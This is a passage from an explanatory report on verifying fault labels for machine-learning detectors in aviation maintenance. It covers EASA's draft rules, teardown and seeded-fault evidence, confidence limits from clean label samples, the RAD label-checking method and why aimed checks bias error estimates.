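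The test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. A company could meet this requirement and still put different recordings of the same bearing in the training and test sets. Whether EASA would accept this depends largely on how strictly it interprets independence.

### Legal status in late 2026

None of these objectives is law yet. Four documents are at different stages:

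| Document | Status | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance | Supervised and unsupervised learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2) |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3) |
| EASA's rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September | Levels 1 and 2, in general terms |
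| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint industry standard | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning |

A detector that alerts an engineer, who then decides what to do, would presumably be Level 1. Level 3 includes operations in which the human user may be remote or not present at all (EASA, 2026).

EASA wrote the rule proposal in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. One of these, Article 10, requires training and test data to be as free of errors as possible. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The Concept Paper puts its objectives on labels under AI assurance, so the final rules will probably contain something similar. The proposal is a general framework.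 A second proposal will apply it to individual areas of aviation, but had not appeared by September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In its terms of reference for the task, EASA lists rules on air traffic management, aerodromes, ground equipment and pilot licensing, as well as all related certification specifications.

A joint committee of two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the industry standard. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting material and use cases to follow in mid-2027. An industry standard isn't binding until a regulator or a contract refers to it. This one matters for labels because EASA expects to refine its own guidance on data quality as the committee's work progresses. If aviation gets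 a detailed method for checking labels, the standard is a likely place for it.

Whatever the final wording, a company will have to decide what evidence is good enough to confirm a label.

### Teardowns, workshop findings and seeded faults

In a teardown, engineers dismantle a part and look for damage. This gives about the most certain evidence available, but only of the part's condition on the day it came off the machine. If engineers find a crack in a gear, they know that the last flight's "faulty" label was right, but they don't know when the crack began, so the labels for the previous weeks remain estimates. A laboratory can sometimes estimate the crack's age from marks on its surface.

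Teardowns are expensive, and mechanics mostly send in parts that already look suspect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 gearboxes have a cracked gear. A detector raises an alarm for 12 of them, mechanics remove those 12, and the workshop confirms the cracks. The other 8 stay in service. The verified records then contain only the 12 faults the detector caught, so it seems to find 100% of faults when it finds 60%.

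Inspecting gearboxes that nobody suspects would reduce this bias. Many parts come in for overhaul on a fixed schedule, whether or not the monitoring system has flagged them, so their condition gives much less biased evidence. The British regulator's request that workshops report on every gearbox they open would have covered these parts too.

A workshop finding from an ordinary repair costs less than a full teardown, because the workshop has to examine the part anyway, but it is weaker evidence. Technicians look for the reported problem and may stop once they have fixed it, and a bench test can miss an intermittent fault, so a "no fault found" result does not confirm that a part is healthy.

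In a seeded fault test, engineers cut a notch or drill a hole in a part themselves, so they know when the fault began and can label every recording correctly from the start. But each test needs a rig and a part to damage, and longer recordings don't make up for having few parts. If a team damages five gearboxes and records 2,000 windows from each, it has 10,000 correct labels but only five faults.

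Artificial faults also differ from natural ones. A machined defect has clean edges and a size the engineer chose, which may be why detectors find such defects much more easily than the damage in an ageing bearing. A notch cut into the edge of a gear tooth would poorly imitate the Turøy crack, which grew largely below the surface. Running parts under heavy load until they fail, as with 14 of the Paderborn bearings, produces more natural damage. However, this takes longer, and the overload may change how the damage develops.

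EASA would like a test set to consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope. By the same logic, seeded faults would supplement confirmed faults from service, not replace them.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a share e of all labels is wrong. If an inspector checks n labels chosen at random, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the value of e at which this chance is 5%, since a higher error rate would very probably have produced at least one wrong label:

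limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Labels checked, none wrong | The error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even with the 1% limit after 300 clean checks, every fault could be recorded as healthy. In the first section's example, only 100 of the 10,000 windows are faulty, and a 1% error rate would allow 100 wrong labels. A labeller who marked every window "healthy" would pass a check of 300 random labels about 5% of the time. One who missed a fifth of the faults and made no other mistakes would pass more than half the time.

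The inspector therefore has to check the two classes separately, and soon runs out of "faulty" labels. If an operator has only 40 faults that a workshop can confirm, finding all 40 labels correct shows that the labelling process gets fewer than 7% of its "faulty" labels wrong. A single mistake among the 40 would raise this limit to 11%. The limits apply to future labels from the same process, because the checks have already settled whether those 40 are right.

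The same limit applies to the detector. If it catches all 40 confirmed faults in testing, it may still miss up to 7% of faults in service. But EASA wants separate training, validation and test sets, so not all 40 would be available for testing. If 20 go into training and 10 into validation, catching the remaining 10 would only show that the detector misses fewer than 26%. Catching the faults in all five seeded gearboxes would only show that it misses fewer than 45%, even though they provide 10,000 windows.

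Checking the "healthy" class would take far more work, because inspectors would have to rule out hidden faults. In the example, 9,821 windows are labelled "healthy". Even in the best case for sampling, where each window came from a different machine, an inspector would have to check nearly 1,400 machines and find no faults to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 20 of the windows are faulty. Twenty missed faults would be a fifth of all the faults, so this check would show only that the records catch most of them.

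A sample of labels provides less evidence when the labels share a source. In the steriliser study, each log entry determined 150 labels, so an inspector who checks 300 cycles from two entries has an effective sample size of two. If the inspector finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 78% of entries are wrong.

EASA's other requirements make the shortage of confirmed faults a bigger problem. According to the Concept Paper, one way to judge whether a dataset is complete is to divide the range of operating conditions into cells and count the data in each. With four conditions, such as speed, load, temperature and altitude, and five ranges for each, there are 625 cells. Forty faults could fill at most about 6% of them, which is too few to support a strong claim about faults. A fleet produces plenty of healthy data in every condition, so a strong claim about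 healthy behaviour is possible.

### Choosing which labels to check

An operator that can afford only a few checks will want to spend them on the labels most likely to be wrong. Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2019), in *RAD*, developed a way to do this for data that arrive continuously. RAD stands for "robust anomaly detector". It begins with a batch of records whose labels are known to be right, and then handles each new batch as follows:

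1. A small neural network predicts the class of each record. If the prediction matches the recorded label, RAD accepts the label.
2. If it doesn't match, a second model predicts the class from the five most similar earlier records. If this prediction matches the label, RAD accepts it after all.
3. If neither prediction matches, an expert supplies the true label.
4. Both models train again on all the accepted and corrected records.

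When 30% of the labels were wrong, the expert had to check about 35% of the records. If those records included nearly all the wrong labels, about six in seven checks found a mistake, compared with about three in ten for random checks.

The researchers also limited the expert to checking 20% of each batch. In 2019 they picked at random from the disputed labels. On records of computing tasks in a Google data centre, accuracy was 87.4%, almost as high as the 88.1% from checking every disputed label. In the 2021 version, Zhao and colleagues ranked the disputed labels. They spent half the checks on the records where the two models differed most and half on those where both models' predictions were least decisive. For photographs of faces, they used a single network and checked the labels with the highest penalty.

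They then compared this with the same number of checks on randomly chosen records. With 30% of the training labels wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test data was:

| Labels checked by the expert | Data-centre tasks | Attacks on a thermostat | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 98.1% | 38.9% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 87.8% | 98.9% | 52.1% |
| 20%, aimed at suspect labels | 90.0% | 99.7% | 67.2% |
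| All disputed labels | 90.8% | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| No wrong labels to begin with | 91.1% | 99.8% | 81.7% |

Aimed checks did better on all three datasets. The difference hardly matters on the thermostat data, which were very easy, but on the data-centre tasks aimed checks recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. They also reduced the need for correct labels at the start. When the first batch shrank from 6,000 records towards 100, the versions without an expert got worse, while the versions with an expert stayed about the same.

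The experiment tested RAD under easier conditions than an aircraft workshop would provide. It used the original labels in place of an expert, so every answer was correct and required no work. Twenty per cent of the data-centre records is more than 10,000 checks, and no workshop would open that many gearboxes. The mislabelled records were also chosen at random, which makes them easy for a model to detect. RAD would fail on late logging, as confident learning does, because both models would learn the wrong labels and those labels would not be sent to the expert.

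The results also provide little evidence about rare faults. In the data-centre records, 0.2% of tasks failed and fewer than 0.1% were evicted, while nearly all the others finished or were killed. At that rate, the test set of 6,000 would contain about a dozen failures, and a detector that missed them all would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

EASA would not accept RAD in its original form, because Issue 02 rules out systems that keep learning in service. An operator could still use RAD on old records to decide which labels to check before training a detector that then stays fixed.

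### Why aimed checks give the wrong error rate

A team that aims its checks at suspect labels cannot use the share it finds wrong as the error rate for the whole dataset.

Suppose 300 of a dataset's 10,000 labels, or 3%, are wrong. A model marks 500 labels as suspect, and 200 of those are wrong. The other 100 mistakes are among the 9,500 unmarked labels. If an inspector checks 200 of the suspect labels at random and finds 80 mistakes, the sample's error rate is 40%, far above the dataset's 3%. Dividing the 80 mistakes by all 10,000 labels gives 0.8%, which is far too low.

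An inspector can estimate the overall error rate by checking both suspected and unsuspected labels, then weighting each group's error rate by the group's size. If 40% of the labels checked from the 500 suspected ones are wrong, and 2 of the 200 checked from the other 9,500 are wrong, the estimate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%. The labels checked in each group must be chosen at random. RAD ranks the most suspicious labels first, so checking them in that order would overstate the error rate even among the suspected labels.

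Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels that match the model's predictions. Two mistakes in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 mistakes in that group instead of 100. An operator therefore has to divide its budget between checking suspect labels and checking labels at random. Checking suspect labels corrects more mistakes and improves the detector, so the training team would prefer it. Random checks correct few labels, but a regulator needs them because they show how accurate the labels are.

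### Should regulators accept only verified labels?

The case for a strict rule on checking labels is that, without one, a detector that copies the mistakes in its records can outscore a flawless detector on a test set drawn from the same records. More data of the same kind will not reveal the problem. The most common mistake in maintenance records, recording a real fault as healthy, is also the most dangerous.

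Operators could object that such a rule would leave them almost no data to learn from. Bristow could not get workshop reports even on gearboxes it had removed, and Boeing's engineers usually have only a few hundred component histories. Healthy labels would be even harder to verify, because nobody can dismantle a gearbox after every flight to confirm that it is sound, and reassembly can introduce faults. EASA also asks for data that represent the conditions of use. A dataset of verified faults would contain mostly those that somebody noticed and then confirmed by removing and opening the component, so a strict rule on labels could make EASA's requirement harder to meet.

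The reply is convincing for training data, because detectors can learn from records with many wrong labels, at least when the mistakes are random. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the detector will learn them, but a verified test set can reveal this before anyone relies on the detector.

The argument for accepting unchecked labels is much less convincing for test data, because no later step would catch the mistakes there. EASA already treats training and test data differently for unsupervised learning, where only the test set needs labels. Applying the same principle to all fault detectors would let operators train on their fleet records and save their few teardowns for the test set.

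Even then, there would be few verified faults. A test on 40 of them supports, at most, a claim that the detector misses fewer than 7% of similar faults. That may be enough if the detector is added to the existing fixed limits, chip detectors and overhauls, because a missed fault would leave the aircraft no worse off than before. An operator who wants to rely on the detector to cancel an inspection would need stronger evidence, because every miss would then count. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 verified faults with no misses.
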